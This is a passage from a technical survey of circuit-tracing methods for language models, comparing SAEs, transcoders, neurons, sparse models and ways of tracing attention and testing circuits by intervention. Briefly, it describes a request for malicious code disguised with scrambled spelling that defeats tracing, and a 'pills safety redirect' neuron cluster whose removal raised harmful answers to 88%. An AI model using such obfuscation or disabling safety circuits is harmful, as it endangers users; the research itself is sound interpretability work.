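For each neuron in the circuit, *ADAG* computes how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each top logit. It then clusters neurons that are similar in both respects, because neurons that respond to the same words can push the output in opposite directions. In standard clusterings of the same data, 10–23% of the neuron pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with at most 0.1% for *ADAG*. A researcher still has to choose the number of clusters.

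One language model then describes each cluster, and another tries to predict the cluster's scores from the description alone. On eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, predictions from descriptions of the inputs had an average correlation with the true scores of 0.78 when an expert wrote the descriptions and 0.77 when they were automatic. For descriptions of effects on the output, the averages were 0.65 for the expert's and 0.81 for the automatic ones. The automatic descriptions had an advantage because each was the best of 20 attempts on this same measure.

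The clusters can also help with less clear-cut behaviour. Llama sometimes answers a confused prompt about leftover pills by recommending that the user take them all. *ADAG* found a cluster of 13 neurons that it labelled "pills safety redirect". Switching the cluster off raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, though it also made a fifth of the answers incoherent.

In a much simpler approach, Patel and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a written description of every feature in a pruned graph and asked it to sort the features into supernodes, add any it had left out, and tidy the result. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with nearly 600.

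The automatic groups were compared with human-made ones on 15 graphs. Given a description of a group, a language model had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. It succeeded 81–93% of the time for the automatic groups and 67% for the human ones. But the automatic method sorts features by their descriptions, so a test based on descriptions favours it. When the model instead had to recognise texts that activate the group's features, it did about equally well with both, scoring 82–84% for the automatic groups and 82% for the human ones.

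The method found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", on 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. It did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. It doesn't use each feature's layer, position or edges, though a human reader would use all three.

Automatic labeling lets researchers search for circuits that nobody thought to look for. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had a language model pick ten for review. Annotating the graphs by hand would take a person at least 1,000 hours. They found two of the ten interesting. In one, Gemma 2 2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and the graph contained several groups of river features, although the text hadn't mentioned water.

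## SAEs, transcoders or neurons as the units traced

The river features in that graph came from a dictionary trained for Gemma 2 2B, and a graph of the same prediction built from other units would have looked different. Most researchers use one of four units:

| Unit | Tracing across an MLP layer | What stays unexplained | Training needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | Estimated with gradients | An error wherever there is an SAE | One SAE for each place traced |
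| Per-layer transcoder feature | Exact edges, with attention fixed | An error in each MLP output | One transcoder per layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature | Exact edges, with attention fixed | An error in each MLP output | One large dictionary for all layers |
| MLP neuron | Estimated with gradients or RelP | Nothing, if one keeps every neuron | None |

The edges are exact only within the stand-in model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that their usefulness also depends on how well the transcoders approximate the original model.

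### Shorter paths with cross-layer features

Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with per-layer transcoders on their 18-layer model, using 10 million features for each. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from a prompt token to the logit had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. Much of the difference comes from chains like the seven Copenhagen features in a row, which a CLT can merge into one. Merging also makes the graph less fragile, because with per-layer transcoders, a single layer without a Copenhagen feature breaks the chain leading back to the word "Copenhagen".

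For another prompt, the two graphs had almost the same completeness (0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the per-layer transcoders) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Path length probably explains most of this difference, because losses multiply along a path in the replacement score. If 80% of the input survives each step, about 60% survives a path of 2.3 steps (0.80^2.3), while at 78% per step, about 40% survives a path of 3.7 steps (0.78^3.7). This check is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that the CLT scores higher mainly because its paths have fewer steps. The original model may really take some of the steps missing from the CLT graph, so a higher replacement score doesn't make that graph more accurate.

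CLTs are also bigger because they have separate decoder vectors for each layer. An 18-layer model's CLT has roughly nine times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, which is partly why CLTs for the Gemma 2 models would take so much compute to train. But a CLT needs fewer features in total to do equally well. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better on some measures and about as good on the rest. The *CLT-Forge* library cuts training time by storing and reusing the model's activations.

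### When errors dominate the graph

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues used 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and the error was still 21.7%.

These percentages don't directly measure how much worse the output gets. Without error nodes to correct it, the replacement version of the 18-layer model had the same most likely token as the original only half the time, while *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model with transcoders. The lower figure comes from a test that excluded easy tokens and the higher one from prompts written for a study of how agents use memory, so the difference doesn't show that the Qwen3 transcoders are better.

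A trace has to stop when it reaches an error node. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model refused a request for malicious code that was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Features related to refusal were active at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out how the model had recognised the request. They weren't surprised, because the prompt looks very different from ordinary text and a dictionary does worst on text unlike its training data. This is a serious problem for studying attacks on models, since attackers often choose strange text on purpose.

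A larger dictionary leaves less unexplained, which can reduce the error nodes, but its features also tend to be narrower. In Ameisen and colleagues' test with the word "during", the features became less general as the CLT grew. Narrower features can leave the researcher with more to group by hand.

### Circuits built from neurons

Tracing neurons requires no additional training and leaves no reconstruction error. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made from neurons can also be as small as those made from SAE features.

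The size of a circuit depends on whether "neuron" means an MLP activation or an entry in the MLP's output vector. Each MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B computes 14,336 activations, then mixes them into an output vector with 4,096 entries. Circuits made from the activations are much smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which encourages features to line up with single activations. Nothing similar encourages features to line up with single entries of the output vector.

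For each of the four sentence structures in the subject–verb agreement task, the units were ranked on 300 pairs of prompts and the resulting circuits were tested on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough with RelP, though the model has almost 460,000 at each position.

The SAE circuits that did about as well as the neuron circuits may have had a small advantage, because they could include error nodes. Neurons also did well when the researchers ranked them on single prompts instead of pairs, and they stayed competitive with SAEs in two Gemma 2 models. These results all concern one grammatical choice, and the comparison didn't include transcoders.

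To test whether people can also interpret neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues traced how a model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores, picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those in an earlier circuit made with a CLT for a different model. The match is less striking because the researchers chose the neurons by hand and already knew the earlier circuit.

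Interventions provide better evidence. The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4, and this changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. They also found one "say a capital" neuron that could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions.

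Some neurons still fit their group names poorly. According to the automatic descriptions, one neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. The diagram also leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Why neurons did worse in 2025

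Ameisen and colleagues had also tried neurons, which did clearly worse than both kinds of transcoder. But they were testing something different, namely how well only the more active neurons could replace whole MLP layers on ordinary text. They set every neuron below a certain activation to zero, choosing the cut-off so that the remaining neurons were about as interpretable as features from their smallest dictionaries.

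Arora and colleagues instead chose neurons by their effect on one decision, and held the others at their averages. Suppose 1,000 neurons always have the same small activation, and each adds 0.01 to the logit of "is". Setting them all to zero lowers the logit by 10, but holding them at their averages changes nothing. Zeroing these neurons would badly hurt the 2025 model, yet an agreement circuit can safely leave them out.

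Both results can be right, because the most active neurons alone may be a poor substitute for an MLP layer even if a few well-chosen ones account for the choice between "is" and "are". Arora and colleagues point out that the 2025 work did not include the simplest comparison, which would use the same gradient-based tracing with all the neurons in place of the CLT.

Shabalin and Piotrowski reran the thresholding test on newer models in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). They kept only the most active neurons in each layer, typically between 32 and 128. In Gemma 3 4B, these neurons did worse than transcoders at reconstructing the MLP outputs and at preserving the model's predictions, as in 2025. They then trained one linear map per layer to correct the output of the kept neurons. This brought the predictions closer to the original model's, by KL divergence, than the transcoders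 did, even though the reconstruction was still much worse.

Some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. The test favours neurons somewhat, because the linear maps were trained directly to match the original predictions, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to reproduce MLP outputs accurately. Discarding the weaker neurons also introduces errors that the full set doesn't have. In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, neurons had lower replacement scores than Google's Gemma Scope transcoders.

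### Many transcoder features are neurons

The choice between neurons and transcoders may matter less than it seems, because transcoder features often closely match single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 openly available transcoders for features whose encoder and decoder vectors both point in nearly the same directions as a single neuron's. They treat each neuron as two units, because its large positive and large negative activations occur on different inputs. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, such features made up only 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of all feature activations. In the 27-billion-parameter version, they made up 82.8% of activations.

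In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders tested. They were much rarer in the early layers.

Neurons are also more reproducible than learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting point. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 closely matched a feature in the other run, and nearly half of those matched a neuron. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately, so a dictionary about 50 times as large had about as many stable features as the layer has neurons. Paulo and Belrose had reported similar instability in SAEs. A feature that appears in only one run may still describe something real, but a circuit that depends on it could look different with a retrained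 dictionary.

Some concepts seem to need a dictionary. For common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the transcoder feature that best detected each phrase and checked the text that activated it most. The feature was active on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, which almost never happened with neurons. Neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but their meanings are more mixed at weaker ones. For example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three neurons that each have several meanings. Transcoder features combine two to four neurons, and some respond only to red.

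Neurons therefore seem a sensible choice for a first look at the late layers of a model without a good dictionary. Transcoders are more worth training for early layers or very specific concepts. The case against the other transcoder features is less settled, because Shabalin and Piotrowski judged whether features match the model's computation by comparing how the transcoder and the MLP layer respond to tiny changes in their input. They didn't test larger interventions, and they studied cross-layer transcoders only briefly.

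### Making the model or the dictionary sparse

Training a model to be easier to trace can also avoid much of this problem. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

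They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted Python equally well.

One of the tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

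1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there.
3. The copied signal determines which mark the model predicts.

Unlike a graph with frozen attention, this circuit includes what makes the head attend to the opening mark. The neurons and attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so it might be possible to understand them without focusing on a particular task.

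Another circuit allowed the researchers to predict a mistake. The model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. This average becomes small in a long list, so the researchers expected the model to treat a long nested list as if it were not nested. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

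Gao and colleagues estimate that their models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of equal ability. They don't expect such models ever to match frontier models, and they had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Some neurons in these models still serve several purposes.

A sparse model may help explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", learned maps that translate its activations into those of an existing four-layer model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second example worked less well. The bridges are approximations, so they also introduce reconstruction errors.

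A milder option is to limit how many neurons can be active instead of how many weights are nonzero. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model described what a neuron responds to, then used the description to guess which of 20 new texts would activate it. Half of the texts did, so random guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model's neurons averaged 0.866, 43% higher than those of an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies about 0.61 for the ordinary model.

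Sparsely connected transcoders limit the connections between dictionary features and leave the original model unchanged, so it takes no extra compute to run. During training, every possible connection between an earlier and a later feature has an on–off switch, and a penalty pushes most switches to off. The remaining connections are the same for every prompt, so researchers don't have to choose a threshold for weak edges afterwards.

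The number of switches is a problem, though, because two layers with 100,000 features each have 10 billion possible connections between them. Narrow features make it hard to keep the connections few. A later feature for sports in general, for example, may need a separate connection from each feature for a particular sport, such as basketball or football. Cutting some connections simplifies the graph but increases the reconstruction error. The attention patterns still come from the original model, so these transcoders can't explain them either.

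## What fixed attention and inactive features hide

Neurons and dictionary features describe what happens at one position in the text. Attention moves information between positions, but a standard attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run. This is still common practice, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for example, treats attention as a constant in its graphs. Standard graphs also leave out every feature that is inactive on the prompt, even if the answer depended on that feature staying inactive. Either limitation can leave the most interesting step of a computation out of the graph.

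### Where a head reads and what it copies

Researchers call the part of a head that chooses where to read its query-key (QK) circuit, and the part that does the copying its output-value (OV) circuit. For the current position i and each position j it could read from, the QK circuit computes

score(i, j) = x_i · W_QK x_j

weight(i, j) = exp score(i, j) / Σ exp score(i, k), summing over positions k up to i

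The OV circuit then produces the head's output:

output(i) = Σ weight(i, j) × W_OV x_j, summing over positions j up to i

Here x_i is the residual stream at position i, and W_QK and W_OV are matrices that stay the same for every prompt.

A feature can influence later features because an attention head copies it or because it changes the attention weights. Freezing those weights keeps only the influence that comes from copying.

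Suppose a head at the last position can read from only two earlier words, "Sally" and "garden", and raises the "Sally" logit by 4 times its weight on "Sally". Both words start with a score of 0, so each gets a weight of 0.5. A feature at the last position then adds 3 to the score of "Sally". This raises the weight on "Sally" to 0.95 and the head's contribution to the logit from 2 to 3.8. In the frozen graph, the "Sally" feature gets an edge of 3.8. The feature that redirected the head gets no edge for this, although removing it would lower the logit by 1.8. The word "National" may have had this kind of influence in the acronym example.

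An edge also adds up all the routes through attention, so it doesn't show which heads carried the information.

### Two graphs that miss the main step

Ameisen and colleagues mostly studied prompts where attention wasn't central. They also found many prompts where it was central and their method failed, and they published two of these.

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. These edges show that the model copied the name from earlier in the text, but not why it copied that word instead of another.

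Researchers could already explain this behaviour, called induction, well in small models. At the first "Sally", one head reads from the previous word and records that "Sally" came after "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", an induction head gives a high score to positions that follow "Aunt", so it reads from "Sally" and copies it. This matching happens in the QK circuits, so it doesn't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method could count as a step backwards here.

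*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* had traced a similar case in GPT-2 small a year earlier. In a text that mentions "WebM" twice, the model predicts "M" after the second "Web". Most of the input to a feature that promotes "M" came from features at the first "M", one of which supplied 35%. The researchers then broke down the induction head's attention score. The largest contributions came from pairing a "Web" feature at the current position with a "preceded by Web" feature at the first "M". They traced the "preceded by" feature to another head, which used positional information to read from the previous token.

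The second published failure is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature active on text after "(B)", a "say B" feature and the token "B" itself. It does not show how the model picked out 1945.

Ameisen and colleagues had to investigate by hand. They found three features that seem to be active on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They guessed that attention at the end of the prompt goes to the option with active "correct answer" features, but they couldn't confirm this from the graph. This failure seems more worrying than the one with "Sally", where earlier research at least suggests what is missing, because readers could easily mistake a tidy graph of "B" for a full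 explanation.

### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added attention patterns to the graphs. Their method relies on the fact that an attention score is a product of two residual streams, each of which is approximately a sum of features. Multiplying out the sums gives

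score(i, j) = Σ a_p a_q (v_p · W_QK v_q) + terms with biases and errors

The sum runs over every pair of a feature p at the query position i and a feature q at the key position j. Each feature has an activation a and a direction v. If a "Mary" feature has an activation of 2, a "preceded by Mary" feature has an activation of 3, and the product in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. If either feature is inactive, the pair adds nothing.

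The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of active features. With 100 active features per position, each head has 10,000 feature pairs for every combination of query and key positions. A 20-token prompt has 210 such combinations, so a model with 144 heads, like GPT-2 small, would have about 300 million feature pairs across all heads.

To avoid inspecting them all, a researcher needs to know which heads matter for the edge in question. Kamath and colleagues calculate how much of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t each head carried:

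head loading = a_s a_t (v_t · W_OV v_s) × the head's attention weight from t's position to s's position

This is practical only when s and t are in neighbouring layers. If they are further apart, information can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. With 12 heads per layer, plus the option of staying in the residual stream, there are 13⁵ (about 370,000) routes across five layers.

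Kamath and colleagues therefore trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Without transcoders, however, the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied. The team had also tried two kinds of dictionary for the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

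### What the pairs reveal

On the "Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the name to the end of the prompt. Their attention scores came partly from a general preference for names and partly from "name of aunt or uncle" features at both positions. The researchers removed these features from the key side of the important heads, about 3–10% of all heads, without changing anything else those heads read. The model then predicted generic aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally".

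The heads that linked "Sally" to the earlier "Aunt" mainly matched first names with the titles in front of them, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." This is looser than the textbook account, in which a head reads from the previous position. Kamath and colleagues left positional information out of their analysis, but it probably matters when a text contains several names with titles, since each name has to be linked to the right title.

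In the multiple-choice question, the important heads matched "correct answer" features on the key side with a constant bias and a set of context features on the query side. Because of the bias, these heads tend to read from correct answers in any context. The query features, which represent contexts that call for a multiple-choice answer, strengthened this tendency. When the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, the model's choice changed.

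This confirms the guess about attention, but the original question remains for an earlier step in the computation. The "correct answer" features got their input from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Error nodes hid how the model combined the two.

The method was most useful on a question that nobody had understood beforehand. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that track whether the statement is true get strong input from fairly generic features on the word "banana". But this input comes through different attention heads, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raised the attention scores of the first set and lowered those of the second, and "red" did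 the reverse. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped to distinguish the correct sum 18 + 5 = 23 from the incorrect 18 + 6 = 23. A graph with frozen attention adds up all the heads, so it would hide the difference between them that determines the answer.

Explaining a score doesn't fully explain attention, because softmax normalizes the scores across positions. A pair of features that adds 3 to the score of every position would be high on the list but leave the attention unchanged. Kamath and colleagues have the scores for all positions, including the negative contributions, but someone has to look through them to find out why a head didn't attend to a different position.

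Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, measure effects on the attention weight after softmax. Their method, ACC++, takes what earlier heads, MLP layers and embeddings wrote to the residual stream and splits it into the directions a head's QK matrix responds to. It ranks these pieces by their estimated effect on the weight, then removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The method doesn't need a dictionary or a second prompt. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, the circuits in Gemma 2 2B averaged 215 edges, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version that used scores before softmax.

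These edges are hard to interpret. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each piece of information and checked whether the description fitted its strongest examples better than random text. Only 63% of descriptions passed this lenient test in GPT-2 small, and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The nodes are also whole heads and MLP layers, so the graph doesn't show how an MLP layer computed its output.

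One behaviour can also be spread over several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a dictionary whose features can each combine the patterns of many heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they typically needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. Studying heads one at a time could therefore be misleading.

A replacement for the whole attention layer might solve this. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined one such replacement, Lorsa, with transcoders in a two-layer model. This produced a clear graph of induction but little else, because the model was too simple to do much more. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a version for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. Attention features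 are nodes in these graphs, and clicking one lists the pairs of features that explain where it attends.

### Training a model to attend to less

The approach in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Each head gets a gate for every combination of a query position i and a key position j:

gate(i, j) = 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j), and otherwise 0

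Here q_i and k_j are the query and key vectors, and the function σ turns their product into a number between 0 and 1. The head multiplies its usual attention weight by the gate, so a closed gate blocks the connection. Further training of an existing model minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss at a chosen target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the target and eases when it is above.

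After this training, GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its attention connections, and the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo used 0.44%. Loss rose slightly in both models, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo.

The researchers then trained CLTs for the ordinary and the sparse GPT-2, and compared ten pruned attribution graphs. To find out what carried an edge, they blocked one head, or one combination of positions within a head, and measured how much of the edge disappeared. This took several hours per graph in the ordinary model but several minutes in the sparse one, where they could skip closed gates because these contribute exactly zero. In the sparse model, they also needed on average 16.1 times fewer combinations of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an edge.

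One example is "The opposite of 'large' is", which GPT-2 completes with "small". In the ordinary model, it took more than 40 heads to account for 80% of the connection from the "large" features to the "small" logit. In the sparse model, it took five, all reading from "large" and writing directly to the last position. Features for "opposite" and "large" mainly determined these heads' keys, and features for bracketed words mainly determined their queries.

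The researchers regard this as agreeing with Kamath and colleagues, who studied a French version of the same task in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that study, suppressing "opposite" features made the model predict synonyms of "small" instead of "large". But those features were on the query side, not the key side. The two models may solve the task differently, so the findings agree only in showing that "opposite" features help to direct attention.

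A bigger reservation is that the sparse graph explains the sparse model, so its circuit is a hypothesis about the original model that still has to be tested. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, it took 61 heads to account for 90% of the original model's preference for the right letter, but only 9 in the sparse model. Further training seems to have reorganised the computation, even though the loss hardly changed. The graphs also cover only GPT-2, because training a CLT for OLMo would have taken too much compute.

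### Features that stay off

Better tracing of attention doesn't reveal the role of inactive features. An edge's weight is proportional to its source's activation, so an inactive feature has no outgoing edges and can't be on any path to the logit. If one feature matters because it keeps another inactive, the graph doesn't show it.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature normally gets an input of 3, which is above its threshold, and lowers the "basketball" logit by 2. On one prompt, a feature for a familiar name lowers that input by 4, so the "can't answer" feature is inactive and the logit is 2 higher than it would otherwise be. But the tracing method attributes none of this increase to the familiar-name feature.

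Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball", but for the unknown name "Michael Batkin" it responds with an apology that it can't find such a person. The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, but features for known people and for questions with known answers suppress them. The ordinary graph for "Basketball" can show where that answer came from, but not why the model answered at all.

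Inactive features matter for explaining why models make things up. When asked to name a paper written by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he hadn't written. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, so his name may have been enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, even without any stored information about his papers. When the researchers inhibited the known-name features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

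To find the suppressed features, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and looked at features active on at least one prompt in each pair. A feature that is active for Batkin but not for Jordan is a candidate. Adding it to the Jordan graph and tracing back from it shows the negative edges from the known-name features, because its input is still a sum of edges even when the total is too low to activate it.

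The comparison works only if the researcher already suspects what matters. Nearly all of the millions of features in the dictionary are inactive on any prompt, so a researcher learns little from inactivity alone. A researcher who chooses "Batkin" as the counterpart assumes that it matters whether the model knows the name. Comparing Jordan with a famous tennis player would probably reveal features for the two sports, but not the "can't answer" features, because both names would suppress them. Contrastive targets have a similar limitation, since the result depends on which alternative token the researcher chose. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that needing a hypothesis takes away some of the appeal of attribution graphs, which is that researchers can explore them without one.

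They suggest searching instead for inactive features that would become active if a single active feature were switched off. This wouldn't require a guess, but it could miss features with more than one suppressor. If a feature for Jordan and a feature for known answers are each strong enough to keep "can't answer" off, it will stay off when only one of them is removed.

Looking at the dictionary's weights across all prompts can still miss suppression between features. These weights exist whether or not the features are active, but many of them are interference with no real role. A natural way to filter out the interference is to keep only connections between features that are often active together. This filter would also remove the connection between a feature and one it reliably suppresses, because the two are almost never active at the same time.

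## Testing a traced circuit by intervention

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, so whatever it implies about the original model is a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use their graphs to find specific hypotheses, for example that feature A activates feature B, which makes token X more likely. To test that hypothesis, researchers change feature A in the original model and check whether B and the probability of X change as predicted. Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which such predictions hold.

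*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that intervention is a somewhat independent test of the graph, even though the features being changed come from the same dictionary, because researchers measure the effect in the original model's output. On the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, swapping the "Texas" features for California ones made the original model answer "Sacramento". If the replacement model worked very differently from the original, it would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

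### Changing a feature that the model doesn't have

The original model has no transcoder features to switch off, so researchers change what a feature would have written. If a feature with activation a writes in the direction d at some layer, multiplying its activation by M changes that layer's MLP output by

(M − 1) × a × d

Setting the multiplier M to 0 removes the feature's contribution. Ameisen and colleagues often used M = −1, which subtracts the contribution twice, because M = 0 often changed the output too little to matter. They suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. A feature's activation is never negative in normal use, so tests with M = −1 push the model into states it wouldn't otherwise reach.

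Cross-layer features complicate interventions because they write to many layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model layer 3 partly responds to what layer 2 wrote. Subtracting the feature's contribution at layer 2 already lowers layer 3's output. If we also subtract its contribution at layer 3, we count part of the effect twice.

Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching to prevent the MLP layers in a chosen range from reacting to an intervention. They calculate the changed MLP outputs for the whole range from the original run and fix the outputs at those values. The model runs normally only after the end of the range. The alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range one layer at a time and lets them take new values.

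Suppose feature A raises a token's logit by 1 directly and by 3 through feature B, which is active only because of A. We then switch A off.

- With constrained patching and a range that ends before B's layer, the original MLP layers can respond. If the graph is right, the logit falls by 4.
- With constrained patching and a range that covers every layer B writes to, B's contribution stays in place and the logit falls by only 1.
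- With iterative patching over that same long range, the logit falls by 4 again, but only because the dictionary recalculated B.

In the last case, the step through B is still a prediction of the replacement model, so it isn't evidence about the original model. Iterative patching also encodes and decodes the features repeatedly, so errors can build up. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for testing edges, even though no single range captures a feature's full effect.

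The intervention tests keep attention patterns fixed at their original values. A standard graph doesn't predict how attention will change, so if attention could move, a mismatch between the graph's predictions and the test results might be unrelated to the edges being tested. The drawback is that the tests, like the graph, miss the effects that features have by redirecting attention.

### 36 + 59

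Addition is a good test case because one can predict what each part of the graph should do. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it completes with "95". They included the prefix "calc:" because their 18-layer model does much better with it, and they wanted to compare the two models.

The graph shows the problem split into parallel paths. One path handles only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The other paths handle approximate size, with varying precision. For example, features for "about 30" and "about 59" lead to a feature for sums near 92. A number near 92 that ends in 5 is probably 95, and the paths converge on features for 95.

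If this is right, damaging one path should leave the other working. Ameisen and colleagues set each group of features to the negative of its original activation and measured all the later groups. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number suppressed the whole last-digit path, including the "6 + 9" features, and left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the numbers did the opposite.

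The model's answers changed in a similar way. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as it should if the size path still works. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91. Adding the remaining last digit to itself would explain the 98, because 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the 91, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these digits.

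As predicted from the graph, the answer stayed in the nineties and its last digit changed. The graph doesn't determine which wrong digit should appear, so whether the answer is 98 or 91 isn't evidence for or against it.

Two further tests gave consistent results. Suppressing the "6 + 9" features spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, and suppressing the features for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider band. A study using a different method adds some support. Ameisen and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues, who studied neurons instead of transcoder features, also found that models add by combining several rough rules about size and remainders. A mistake peculiar to transcoders wouldn't explain this agreement.

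### Two paths to "basketball"

The graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" leads to a simpler prediction. If the path from the name runs parallel to the path from "plays" and "sport", suppressing one should lower the "basketball" logit without much affecting the other path. If the model instead uses the sport features to look up Jordan, suppressing them should also weaken the Jordan features.

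Ameisen and colleagues found a large effect on the logit in both cases and a comparatively small effect on the other group. Suppressing the features for discussions of basketball, an intermediate step on the Jordan path, also had a large effect on the logit.

The researchers don't require every part of a circuit to be necessary, partly because a circuit can contain parallel paths. If two paths each push strongly enough towards the same answer, the model may still give that answer after losing either one, but a good explanation should include both.

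### Results over many features

Case studies can be selective, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran three broader tests on their 18-layer model.

The first test removed every feature in turn on 20 prompts and used KL divergence to measure how far the model's output distribution moved. A feature's influence score, which counts all its paths to the logit, predicted the size of this effect best, followed by its direct edge to the logit and then its activation.

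The second test measured how much removing each feature in a graph changed the activations of later features, relative to their original values. For each pair of features, this change was compared with the pair's influence in the graph. The Spearman correlation between the two, averaged over 20 prompts, was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so 1 would mean that pairs with more influence in the graph always had larger effects in the model, and 0 would mean no relationship. Few pairs had a lot of influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse.

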